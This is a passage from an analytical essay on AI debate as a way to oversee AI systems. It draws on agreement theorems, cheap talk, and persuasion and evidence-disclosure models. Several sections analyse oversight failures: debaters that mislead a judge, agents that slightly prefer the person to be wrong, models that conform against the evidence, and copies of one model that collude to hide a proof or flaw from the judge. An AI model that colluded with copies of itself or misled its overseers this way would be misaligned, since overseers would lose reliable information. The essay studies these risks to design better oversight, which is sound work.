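In the 70% example, B's signal is worth 0.119 bits to a judge who knows nothing else, but only 0.100 bits to one who already knows A's. Signals that lose value in this way are substitutes. The two fair coins are complements, since B's coin is worth nothing alone and a full bit to someone who knows A's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates the difference with medical tests. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the results as independent will become too confident. But two tests for different subtypes of a disease may complement each other.

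Kong and Schoenebeck use a definition based on independence. Write $X_A$ and $X_B$ for the debaters' private information and $Y$ for the right answer. The information is substitutes if $X_A$ and $X_B$ are independent given $Y$, so that someone who knew the answer could learn nothing about one signal from the other. It is complements if $X_A$ and $X_B$ are independent when the answer is unknown. The connection with value comes from an identity:

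$$I(X_A;X_B)-I(X_A;X_B\mid Y)=I(X_B;Y)-I(X_B;Y\mid X_A).$$

The right side is the value that B's information loses once A's is known. For substitutes, the second term on the left is zero, so B's information cannot become more valuable. For complements, the first term is zero, so B's information cannot become less valuable. Many pairs of signals are neither substitutes nor complements.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, measure value by the reduction in average squared error instead. At any point in a conversation, the transcript narrows A's possible signals to some set $S$ and B's to some set $T$. Let $\text{err}(\cdot)$ be the average squared error of the best estimate from the information in the brackets, over the cases that remain. Their condition, rectangle substitutes, is that for every $S$ and $T$

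$$\text{err}(S,X_B)-\text{err}(X_A,X_B)\;\le\;\text{err}(S,T)-\text{err}(X_A,T).$$

The left side is the value of A's exact signal to someone who already knows B's, and the right side is its value to someone who knows only the transcript. Before anyone speaks, the two sides are 0.029 and 0.040 in the 70% example, so the condition holds. They are 0.25 and 0 in the fair-coin example, so it fails. The condition has to hold for every $S$ and $T$ because a conversation could otherwise reveal the overlapping evidence and leave only complements.

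Two copies of a model that have received exactly the same information are an extreme case of rectangle substitutes, because the second copy's information adds nothing once the first's is known.

### Why agreement pools substitutes

Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem has a short proof. After a transcript $M$, say that $n$ parties are within $\varepsilon$ of consensus if each party's private information would add at most $\varepsilon$ bits to what a listener has already learned from $M$. If the information is substitutes, then

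$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y\mid M)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y\mid M)\;\le\; n\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the information the parties have not yet pooled. The first inequality holds because substitutes are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and they remain substitutes after any transcript. The second inequality is the definition of consensus. So if two debaters could each add at most 0.01 bits, at most 0.02 bits are missing. With the fair coins, each debater alone could add nothing, yet a whole bit is missing.

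Like the judge in earlier examples, the listener in this theorem knows only the prior and the transcript. An ideal judge therefore ends up with all but $n\varepsilon$ bits of what the debaters know. The theorem holds however the debaters take turns, and they need not announce exact probabilities.

Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result for squared error. Let $a$ and $b$ be the final estimates of A and B, and let $\mu$ be the estimate they would reach with all their information pooled. Under rectangle substitutes,

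$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{implies}\quad \mathbb{E}[(\mu-a)^2]\le 10\,\varepsilon^{1/3},$$

and the same holds for $b$. To see why, divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals with suitably placed boundaries. Since A and B nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval. B can therefore usually guess A's interval, and would learn little from hearing it. B might still learn something from A's exact signal. But by the substitutes condition, that signal is worth no more to B than to an outsider who knows only the interval. It is worth little to the outsider, because A's estimate cannot move far within a narrow interval. So B must already be close to $\mu$.

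This guarantee is numerically weak. To ensure that each estimate is typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled one, the bound requires A and B to be typically within 0.006 points of each other. But if the signals violate the substitutes condition by at most $\delta$ on average, the bound on the error grows by only $\delta$. The theorem also shows that, for substitutes, two people who are close to agreement stay fairly close, so they cannot almost agree for a long time and then disagree violently.

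Agreement among many reasoners can be very informative. In *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) show that if a group's signals are independent given the answer, and the members' probabilities become common knowledge by any route, the common probability is exactly the one they would get by pooling every signal. Because the signals are independent, their weights of evidence (the logarithms of the likelihood ratios) add up, and the pooled probability rises with the total. Each member knows the agreed probability and its own signal, and the signal gives it no reason to depart from that probability. Hence, among the cases that lead to this agreed probability, no member's weight of evidence is correlated with the pooled probability, and so neither is the total. But since the pooled probability rises with the total, the two can be uncorrelated only if neither varies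 across these cases, so the agreed probability determines the pooled one.

The group's chance of choosing wrongly then shrinks exponentially as the group grows. If the members' weights of evidence are merely uncorrelated given the answer, the guarantee is weaker. A group of $n$ members that agrees on a probability chooses correctly with probability at least $1-4D/(n+D)$, where $D$ measures how noisy each signal is. For signals that are right 70% of the time, $D$ is 5.25, so the bound is 80% for 100 members and 98% for 1,000.

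Larger groups are no more accurate in two other examples from Mossel and colleagues. In the first, each member holds one random bit and the question is whether the sum is odd. Everyone puts the probability at 1/2, and the group is right half the time. In the second, a "Senate" of 100 members pools its signals and announces only its verdict. Everyone else finds the verdict more convincing than their own signal and adopts it, so they all agree on what to do, but the decision uses only the Senate's 100 signals.

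### Agreement without Bayesian reasoners

The theorems so far assume that the debaters are Bayesians and that they share a common prior, which are premises 1 and 2 of the argument against debate. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a condition on the parties' track records.

In their setting, a predictive model and a person, such as a doctor, consider a new case every day. They take turns stating a probability until they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then both learn the outcome. Take all the days on which, at a given round, the doctor had just said 40% and the model replied 70%. The model is conversation-calibrated if the event happened on 70% of those days, and likewise for every other round and pair of figures. In symbols, for each round, each reply $v$ and each preceding figure $v'$,

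$$\sum_{t\,:\,\text{reply }v\text{ to }v'}(v-y_t)=0,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the event happened on day $t$ and 0 if it didn't. The condition on the doctor is the same. The full version allows for small errors and groups similar figures together.

If both are conversation-calibrated, then on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days they come within $\varepsilon$ after at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}\delta}$$

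rounds, which matches Aaronson's bound for Bayesians. With an allowance for errors in a finite record, the bound doubles. The reason is that at each round one of two things happens. If most replies are within $\varepsilon$ of the preceding figure, most of the conversations end there. If most replies are further away, calibration implies that the reply is right on average and the preceding figure was off by more than $\varepsilon$. The average squared error on those days then falls by at least about $\varepsilon^2$. Neither can happen many times, because the conversations run out or the error does. A long conversation is therefore a sign that the parties' predictions have improved a great deal.

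Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian's probability has to be right given the whole conversation and all of the Bayesian's own evidence, which requires a correct prior and may take an impossible amount of computation. Conversation calibration involves only the last two figures, and anyone with the records can check it. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it automatically, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever its partner is. But the algorithm's guarantee needs a record on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ days long, which is about a billion days for agreement to within 10 points on 90% of days.

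This result makes premise 4, that sincere disagreement cannot last, harder to reject. Honest debaters that are calibrated to each other will usually stop disagreeing, even without being Bayesians or having a common prior. A defender of debate therefore cannot dismiss the premise just because language models may not meet those two conditions.

Calibration does not prevent false consensus, though. In the two-coin example, "1/2" is perfectly calibrated, because the coins differ half the time. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two requirements. Among the days with a given pair of figures, each party must predict at least as well as every rule in some class of rules that use only its own evidence. And whenever a rule that uses the pooled evidence can beat a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's evidence must also beat the constant guess,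 if only slightly. The fair coins fail the second requirement. The paper also proves that when Bayesians with a common prior agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear formula in their combined evidence, whatever the prior. For the fair coins that formula always gives 1/2, so this guarantee does not rule out a false consensus on 1/2.

### What a judge can learn from debaters who agree

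The nine-state example already counted against premise 5, that a judge learns only from sincere disagreement that lasts. The 60% coin is a clearer case, because hearing both debaters raises the judge's accuracy to 100%, from at most 60% with either one alone. So the conclusion that a second debater adds nothing fails too.

Lasting disagreement does not ensure that the judge learns about the question either. Two debaters with no evidence and different priors could assign a claim probabilities of 80% and 20% forever, and the judge would learn only their priors from the transcript.

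Anyone designing a debate faces a tradeoff, because the second debater is most valuable when the debaters' information is complements, which is also when their agreement is least trustworthy. When their information is substitutes, agreement is safe to trust, but the second debater adds less.

An experiment with language models also counts against premise 5. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two models gave different answers and exactly one was right. In one condition, the models debated, and each had to defend its original answer for five turns. In another, they looked for the crux of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answer, and they reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative conversations, 57.0% after reading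 two arguments the models made independently, and 49.2% after the debates. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

A judge who knew which model in each pair was more accurate could have done slightly better than with debate by always trusting that model, which was right 64.6% of the time on average. With stronger judges, debate beat this strategy by about three points. Agreement also carries a risk, because the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in at least 99.5% of cases. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer. Some of these cases may be false consensus, while in others the models' combined reasons may have favoured the wrong answer.

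Language models can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) examines teams of copies of the same model that discuss a question with no judge and no assigned sides. On hard multiple-choice questions, at least one copy of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 69.3% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 45.0% of the time. The paper attributes such losses mainly to conformity. The gap overstates how much knowledge the teams lost, since a copy may have been right by luck.

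In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave models a wrong answer. The activations of models that gave in still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Aumann's theorem does not describe this kind of agreement, because the debater is no longer stating its own posterior. Conversation calibration would expose the problem over time, since a debater that gives in regardless of the evidence will have a poor record on the days when it gives in.

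### Questions whose parts count only together

Some real questions resemble the two coins. Suppose A has read the file containing a function that no longer checks its input, and B has read the file that passes users' text to that function. Neither fact alone is alarming, so A and B may both report a low chance of a security flaw, even though the two facts together reveal one.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study a mathematical model of such reasoning. In a version with three steps, the facts $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chances. A knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, and B knows $b_2$. The probability that the answer is yes is

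$$p=\tfrac12+0.20\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

The later facts matter only in combination with the earlier ones. Suppose $b_1$ and $b_3$ are $+1$ and $b_2$ is $-1$. A begins with 70%, which reveals $b_1$. B replies with 55%, which reveals $b_2$. A can now work out the whole formula and announces 45%, the pooled figure. If they exchange only verdicts instead, A says yes and so does B. But B would have said yes with either value of $b_2$, so A learns nothing about $b_2$ and says yes again. They agree on a verdict that the pooled evidence contradicts, which happens in a quarter of all cases.

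The exchange of probabilities works here because $b_1$ shifts the probability on its own. If the first two weights were zero, A and B would both keep saying 1/2, as with the coins. False consensus is thus most likely when an incomplete argument doesn't shift the probability at all, just as half of an encryption key is useless without the other half. Evidence in a criminal case usually does shift it, because a motive makes a suspect somewhat more likely to be guilty even before anyone places the suspect at the scene.

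Debaters could try to fix this by sharing their evidence and reasoning as well as their probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested this on small mazes, where two language-model agents each saw half of the squares. When the agents passed on their full responses, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. The agents did better when they exchanged only probabilities, which the researchers had corrected for past errors. Much of GPT-5.4-nano's improvement came from correcting its tendency to favour moves up or left, when the correct move was nearly always down or right.

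## Debaters who agree on the facts but are paid to oppose each other

Suppose the debaters are no longer honest and each wants only to win. Both know which answer is right, and they share the judge's prior. They oppose each other only because they were assigned opposite sides, so premise 5 implies that the judge can learn nothing from them. This is true unless the debaters can show the judge evidence as well as talk.

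### Why talk alone cannot inform the judge

Suppose the debaters have only cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, that the judge cannot check, and that the debaters can make equally easily whatever the truth is. The judge uses some rule to turn the transcript into a verdict. The rule can be arbitrarily complex and may involve chance, but it can depend only on the transcript.

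1. A plan for A lays down what A will say after every possible exchange, and a plan for B does the same for B. Since the debate has a fixed length and a finite vocabulary, each debater has finitely many plans.
2. When A follows plan $i$ and B follows plan $j$, the judge's rule gives A some probability $W_{ij}$ of winning. B wins with probability $1-W_{ij}$, so the game is zero-sum.
3. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, there is a number $v$ such that A can win with probability at least $v$ whatever B does, and B can hold A to at most $v$ whatever A does. Either debater may have to choose among its plans at random to achieve this.
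4. In equilibrium, A therefore wins with probability exactly $v$. If A won less often, A would switch to the strategy that guarantees $v$. If A won more often, B would switch to the strategy that holds A to $v$.
5. The numbers $W_{ij}$ depend only on the plans and the judge's rule, and these are the same whatever the truth is. So $v$ is the same too.

It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A is right})=\Pr(\text{A wins}\mid\text{B is right})=v.$$

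The verdict is independent of the truth. If A is right with prior probability $p$ and the judge picks A with probability $v$, the judge's accuracy is $pv+(1-p)(1-v)$, which is never more than the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A judge who starts out 70% confident in one answer could do at least as well by ignoring the debate and picking that answer. The proof covers every rule the judge could use to reach a verdict, so better instructions to the judge would not help.

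The transcript might still contain traces of the truth that are too weak to change the verdict. Suppose the judge starts at 90% for A and always ends up picking A. Neither debater then has anything to gain or lose, and they might let slip something that moves the judge to 85% or 95%. Even this disappears if each debater's reward is the probability that the judge finally gives its answer. Write $q$ for the judge's posterior that A is right. For a Bayesian judge,

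$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{A is right}]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{B is right}]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}.$$

By the minimax argument the left side is zero, so $q$ never moves from $p$.

The closest published counterpart is a definition in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025). In that model, the true state of the world limits which arguments each side can make. The available arguments define a zero-sum game, and the value of that game is a debater's chance of winning in that state. Cheap talk is the special case in which the same arguments are available in every state, so the chance of winning is also the same in every state.

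A debater trying to win wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. A well-known result on cheap talk looks more hopeful, but it concerns parties whose preferred decision depends on the truth. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) cites this result, a 2002 theorem by Marco Battaglini in which two informed parties can usually reveal everything through cheap talk if the uncertainty has several dimensions.

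The proof also needs both debaters to know the same things. In the earlier example with two fair coins, each debater sees only its own coin. A argues that they landed the same way and B that they landed differently. The judge asks each debater for its result and rules for A if the reports match. If B reports truthfully, A will win half the time whatever it says, so it has no reason to lie, and the same is true of B. The judge can then be right every time, on a question where honest probabilities revealed nothing. But this equilibrium is fragile, because the debaters have no reason to tell the truth either. If everyone knows that A's coin lands heads 60% of the time and A reports truthfully, B does best by always claiming tails, and the judge's rule stops working. Two copies of a model that have read the same material have no private information of this kind.

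### Proof, and what its absence tells the judge

Now let the truth make a difference to what the debaters can show. Each answer is equally likely to be right, and only the side that is right can have a proof. It finds one with probability 0.6. A debater that has a proof shows it, because showing it wins. The judge sees a proof 60% of the time and has to guess otherwise, so the verdict is right in

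$$0.6+0.4\times0.5=80\%$$

of debates. The debaters never disagreed about anything, and the judge's accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. Premise 5 is false.

Suppose instead that A would find a proof with probability 0.8 when it is right, and B with probability 0.4. If neither shows one, the reason could be that A is right and was unlucky, which has a probability of 20%, or that B is right and was unlucky, which has a probability of 60%. The probability that B is right is then

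$$\frac{0.6}{0.2+0.6}=75\%.$$

A judge who rules for B after silence is always correct when B is right and correct 80% of the time when A is right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. In legal terms, the judge puts the burden of proof on A, the side that could more easily meet it.

To find out what the second debater contributes, we can remove B and let A argue alone.

| If nobody shows a proof, the judge | A alone, finding proof with 0.6 | A and B, both with 0.6 | A with 0.8, B with 0.4 |
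|---|---|---|---|
| flips a coin | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| picks the likelier answer | 80% | 80% | 90% |

B's presence raises accuracy by 15 percentage points for a judge who draws no conclusion from silence, but not at all for a judge who interprets silence correctly, because A's failure to produce a proof is already evidence for B. The same is true in the last column, where the second judge would also have reached 90% with A alone. When each debater finds a proof with probability 0.6, adding B does give this judge more information, 0.60 bits instead of 0.40, and makes the judge certain of the verdict in 60% of debates instead of 30%. But for accuracy, the claim that debate adds nothing to asking one system holds here for an ideal judge who knows how often A would find a proof.

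The judge has to know a lot to do this. In the last column, a judge who mistakenly thought B was the better searcher would rule for A after silence and be right only 70% of the time.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what an interested party wants. For example, if A always has a proof when it is right, a sceptical judge treats silence as an admission that A is wrong, so A alone reveals everything. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for the missing knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one condition for full revelation as requiring that, in every state of the world, some party wants that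 state known. A debate between two answers meets this condition because the debater with the right answer always wants the judge to know it. Full revelation also requires that this debater can always prove its case, which it sometimes cannot do in the examples above.

Hyun Song Shin's 1998 model is closer to those examples. In it, two opposed advocates each receive their own signal, which they can prove or conceal. Shin showed that the judge always learns more from the two advocates than from seeing one such signal directly. The judge must know how likely each advocate was to have evidence in order to interpret silence. The result also compares two signals with one, so it hardly applies to two copies that have exactly the same evidence.

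Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi asked in 1995 how much the parties must be able to prove. When opposed parties know the same facts, partial proof can be enough, and the judge can simply believe a claim unless the other side refutes it. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 files contains a bug and A has to name it. A cannot show that the file is the right one without a full analysis, but if A names the wrong file, B can point to the buggy line in another. The judge needs to know only that B can refute any false claim and will want to, not how often anyone finds evidence. This is the economic version of the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It works only if B has enough computing power to find the buggy line and the judge has enough to recognise it.

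Opposed rewards can also affect how much evidence debaters find. The examples used a fixed chance of finding a proof, but in practice that chance depends on effort. In a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gathering evidence takes effort that nobody can observe, and pay can depend only on the final decision. According to the summary by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two advocates with opposed interests then serve the employer better than one unbiased investigator, because they find more evidence or cost less to employ.

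### Debaters who choose what to investigate

So far, the debaters have had to work with whatever evidence they were given. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the persuader chooses an experiment before anyone knows the truth. The listener sees both the experiment's design and its result, so the persuader cannot lie, but can choose what the experiment leaves uncertain.

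Suppose a program has a 30% chance of having a security flaw. Debater A argues that it has one, and the judge will side with A only if the probability of a flaw reaches 60%. With no evidence, A always loses. If A reveals the truth, A wins 30% of the time. A does better with a test that flags every flawed program and two in seven of the sound ones. The test flags half of all programs, and a flagged program has a 60% chance of being flawed, so A wins half the time. By the judge's own standard the test doesn't help, because at exactly 60% the judge has no reason to prefer one verdict to the other.

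A second debater, B, wants the opposite verdict and can also run tests. Ravindran and Cui (2020) show in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium of this kind of game. Their argument begins with the fact that either side can reveal everything on its own, which would give A a win rate of 30%. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, A must win exactly 30% of the time in any equilibrium.

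Suppose B leaves some doubt by using a test that is right 80% of the time. If the program passes B's test, the odds of a flaw fall from 3:7 to 3:28. A can respond with a test that flags every flawed program and one in fourteen sound ones. A flag multiplies the odds by 14, raising them to 3:2, or 60%. A therefore wins on every flagged program, whatever B's test showed, and A's test flags 35% of programs. B would have done better to reveal the truth. The same is true whenever B's test leaves doubt, because A can always make its flag strong enough to outweigh B's inconclusive results.

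Ravindran and Cui prove that every equilibrium is fully revealing exactly when, for each pair of possible states, some debater's reward is not a straight-line function of the judge's probability between them. A reward for the verdict meets this condition because it jumps when the judge's probability reaches 60%. If the reward is instead proportional to the judge's final probability, no test can change a debater's average reward, because a Bayesian judge's posterior equals the prior on average. Revealing nothing and revealing everything are then both equilibria. The kind of reward matters only for debaters that choose their tests before they know the answer, because a debater that already holds a proof gains from showing it under either kind.

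When the judge chooses from a finite list of verdicts, full revelation does not have to include every detail. The judge still learns enough to give the verdict that full knowledge would support, provided nobody is indifferent between verdicts in any state.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, had reached a similar conclusion under the stronger assumption that each persuader can correlate its experiment with the other's in any way. Ravindran and Cui need only experiments that are independent given the truth. Both papers assume that experiments cost nothing, that the persuaders have a wide choice of them, and that everyone has the same prior. Persuasion works differently when priors differ. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the persuaders start without private information, though Ravindran and Cui find that limited private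 information rarely changes the result.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that their judge can process any amount of information without effort, so no persuader can obscure what another has revealed by adding more information. This is hard to accept in AI debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters and reads a short transcript. Equilibrium play is also a strong assumption, because *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) proves that even finding one persuader's best response to the others is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

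An example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows what can go wrong when the choice of experiments is too narrow. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can test its own drug or stay silent.

| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 tests |
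|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 silent** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 tests** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The entries are the shares of customers who buy from company 1 and company 2. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both run tests. But if each could test its rival's drug, it would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. Similarly, a debate protocol that only lets each side support its own answer should lose much of the benefit of competition, and letting each side attack the opponent's answer should restore it.

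### When the judge has time for only part of the evidence

In the main model of Kovařík and Carey, the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and both debaters know all of them. They take turns revealing features, $N$ each. The judge can check only one feature per debate, but this is enough to deter lying because the opponent can point out any lie, which the judge can then check and punish.

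If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate leads the judge to the truth, since either debater can reveal everything relevant by itself. With $N+1$ relevant features, the judge's error can reach its maximum. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways debate can fail.

- **Unfair questions.** The answer is yes only if ten features are all 1. The honest debater needs ten turns to prove it, while its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.
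- **Unstable debates.** The answer depends on whether a sum is odd or even. As with the two coins, the judge learns nothing until the last feature is out. If the judge expects most features to be 0, the judge is confident after every turn and changes sides each time someone reveals a 1.
- **Stalling.** A debater reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The honest side must spend a turn showing the fix, or several turns if the fix has several parts.

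The judge in this model considers only the value of each feature shown and ignores the debaters' reasons for showing it. This causes the first failure. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the honest debater has shown eight 1s after eight turns, the naive judge puts the probability of yes at 1/4. But the opponent never showed a 0, even though doing so would have won the debate in a single turn. A judge who interprets silence as in the proof examples would conclude that there is no 0 to show.

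Debate works better when the evidence is independent, so that each feature shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the odds start even. One item for the claim multiplies the odds by eight and four others each double them, while two items against it each divide them by four. Together these give odds of 8:1, or 89%. The judge is at 50% after two turns each, 67% after three, and reaches 89% only after five. A short debate therefore favours the side whose case rests on a few strong points. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably far from the truth if swapping the order of speakers would greatly change the debaters' rewards.

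In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the judge designs the rule knowing the prior and which arguments each side would have in each possible state. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has only 8, but the politician does not know which economist has more and has time for only four cases from each, which both can supply. The politician checks the cases, and anyone who submits a false one loses.

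The politician can use an arbitrary preference to detect which economist has more cases. For example, the politician might favour countries with seven letters in their names, since the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that qualify. In a general version, the politician ranks every possible submission at random, announces the ranking, and rules for the economist whose submission ranks higher. If each economist submits one case, the economist with 8 cases wins $8/40=20\%$ of the time. If each submits four, the larger side has 35,960 possible submissions and the smaller side has 70, so the expected error falls to about 0.2%. If each economist also knows the other's cases, a different random rule reduces the error to below 0.004%.

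The judge has to commit to the rule in advance, and finding a good one can be hard, since even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. Having more arguments does not always help the side that is right. In one example, three arguments beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. If the right side always holds only the argument that beats its opponent's, the judge never errs. If it holds all three but cannot see which one its opponent has, the judge errs at least one time in six under any rule.

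### Debaters who care a little about the truth

Most AI systems will not want only to win. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a person, Alice, who consults several AI systems with different goals. They require that some weighted average of the systems' utilities matches Alice's utility $u$, up to a constant $c$ and an error $\varepsilon$, for every action $a$ and state $y$:

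$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Alice's utility must lie near the convex hull of the AI systems' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of theirs must be close to hers. For example, a doctor might consult models built by drug companies, each with the goal of helping the patient but also of selling its own company's drug. Because the doctor can prescribe only one drug, the commercial interests add up to a constant, and the average of the models' goals matches the doctor's goal without any single model having to be trustworthy.

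If one perfectly aligned system could tell Alice her best action, she does almost as well in every equilibrium, losing at most $2\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose each of two debaters gets 1 for winning and a small bonus $\kappa$ whenever the verdict is right, but the verdict is right only a fraction $r$ of the time. If either debater switched to full disclosure, the judge would always be right, and the outcome would be the same whichever debater switched. Their chances of winning would still add up to 1, so their combined reward would be higher by $2\kappa(1-r)$. At least one of them would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation is not an equilibrium.

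With $\kappa=0$ the argument gives no guarantee, because rewards that depend only on the verdict cannot average out to a goal that depends on the truth. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is then 1/2, so a loss of $2\varepsilon = 1$ could be total.

The theorem also relies on commitment. Each system fixes its way of conversing before it knows the facts, as happens when a developer deploys a model with fixed weights, and Alice knows what each system will do. A judge can come closer to this knowledge by watching the same models argue many questions with known answers. Without commitment, a debater that knows it is wrong would compare a win worth 1 with a bonus of $\kappa$, and would still have an incentive to mislead the judge.

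Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition by rewording one prompt up to 100 times and having a language model rate films and ethical scenarios under each version. The target was the average human rating for the films and the original prompt's ratings for the scenarios. In both cases, the best weighted average of the versions' ratings came substantially closer to the target than any single version did. This works because the versions err in different directions. Averaging two copies with the same bias changes nothing, because they have the same utility.

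In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) describes a protocol in which AI agents who all know the truth take turns naming an answer, and each hears the earlier ones. If they all agree, the person must accept their answer. Otherwise they debate, presenting evidence for many rounds, and the person picks one of the answers named. Each piece of evidence raises its answer's score by 1, or by $1+\lambda$ if the answer is true, and the person does not consider why the agents chose that evidence. The person also selects one of the agents who gave the winning answer. Each agent wants to be selected, and also puts a small weight $\epsilon$, positive or negative, on the person being right.

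With two possible answers, the outcome depends on whether the number of agents is odd or even.

| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| True answer slightly easier to support, agents slightly prefer the person to be wrong | all give the true answer | all give the false answer |
| True answer slightly harder to support, agents slightly prefer the person to be right | all give the false answer | all give the true answer |

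In the first row with two agents, if the first agent names the false answer, the second can name the true one and win the debate, since the evidence for it is slightly stronger. So the first names the true answer, and the second agrees because opposing it would mean losing. With three agents, the larger group always wins, because two streams of evidence outweigh one. The agents' slight malice, rather than the strength of the evidence, then decides which answer they settle on.

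In all of these equilibria the agents agree, so no debate takes place. With two agents and slightly stronger evidence for the truth, the person always gets the right answer without reading any arguments, because each agent can predict how a debate would end. For the threat of a debate to work, the debate may have to be long. If the person starts at 80% for the false answer and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the debate needs at least 14 rounds. The reversal between two agents and three is a reason for caution about the whole result, because it depends on tiny preferences and on a judge who only adds up evidence.

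### Collusion between copies

Two debaters in a strictly zero-sum debate cannot gain by colluding, because their rewards add up to the same total whatever they do, even if they repeat the game or take turns winning. Collusion becomes possible when both can gain at once. Kovařík and Carey give two examples: a protocol that rewards both debaters if both answers look good, and one that penalises both if the debate is inconclusive. Each debater may then keep quiet about the other's faults if the other does the same.

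The shared interest could also lie outside the protocol. In the earlier debate, where the right side finds a proof with probability 0.6, a proof might also expose a flaw that both copies of a model would like to hide. Each copy then gets 1 for winning, plus $s$ whenever the judge sees no proof. If the judge flips a coin when neither side shows a proof, a debater who has one gets 1 for showing it and $\tfrac12+s$ on average for hiding it. It will show the proof unless $s$ is more than 1/2, so competition can bring out the proof even when the shared interest in hiding it is fairly strong.

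The judge can strengthen the incentive by always ruling for B after silence. A then gets only $s$ for hiding a proof, so it will show the proof unless $s$ is more than 1. B no longer has a reason to show anything, but the judge's accuracy is still 80%.

This assumes that each copy looks after itself. The result changes if the copies agree on a policy before they know which of them will be right. With the coin, each wins half of all debates whether they show their proofs or hide them, but hiding always brings in $s$, so both prefer to hide their proofs for any positive $s$. Putting the burden of proof on A does not prevent this if the copies swap sides from one debate to the next. Two unrelated debaters would need some way to enforce such a pact, because whoever held a proof would be tempted to break it. Copies of one model, however, run the same policy in both roles and may reason that whatever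 one decides, the other will too.

Training can discourage this if each side's reward reinforces only that side's own statements, because the model then learns to win in whichever role it has. But a model that cared about the total reward of both copies wouldn't care who won a zero-sum debate, since the total is fixed, and even a slight outside interest would determine what it did.

Equilibrium analysis can hide the problem. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's persuasion model, full revelation is an equilibrium even if every persuader would prefer to reveal nothing, because once one reveals everything, the others cannot take it back. They call this prediction unappealing and suggest looking at the least informative equilibrium instead. In that equilibrium, two copies of an AI system with the same secret may both stay silent about it.

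In Ravindran and Cui's model, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium as long as some subset of the debaters, even a single pair, plays a zero-sum game with suitable rewards. This holds regardless of the other debaters' incentives. A designer who worries that two copies will collude could therefore add debaters from elsewhere, but the new debaters must be opposed to each other and able to investigate whatever the copies might hide.

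## Judges and debaters with limited computing power

The reasoners in Aumann's framework are logically omniscient, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know. A mathematical statement is true either in every possible state or in none, so the common prior gives it a probability of 1 or 0 from the start, and no evidence can change a Bayesian's mind about it. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Any of Aumann's reasoners who knows its digits also knows the two primes. These reasoners could not disagree about the factors or learn anything from a proof or a calculation.

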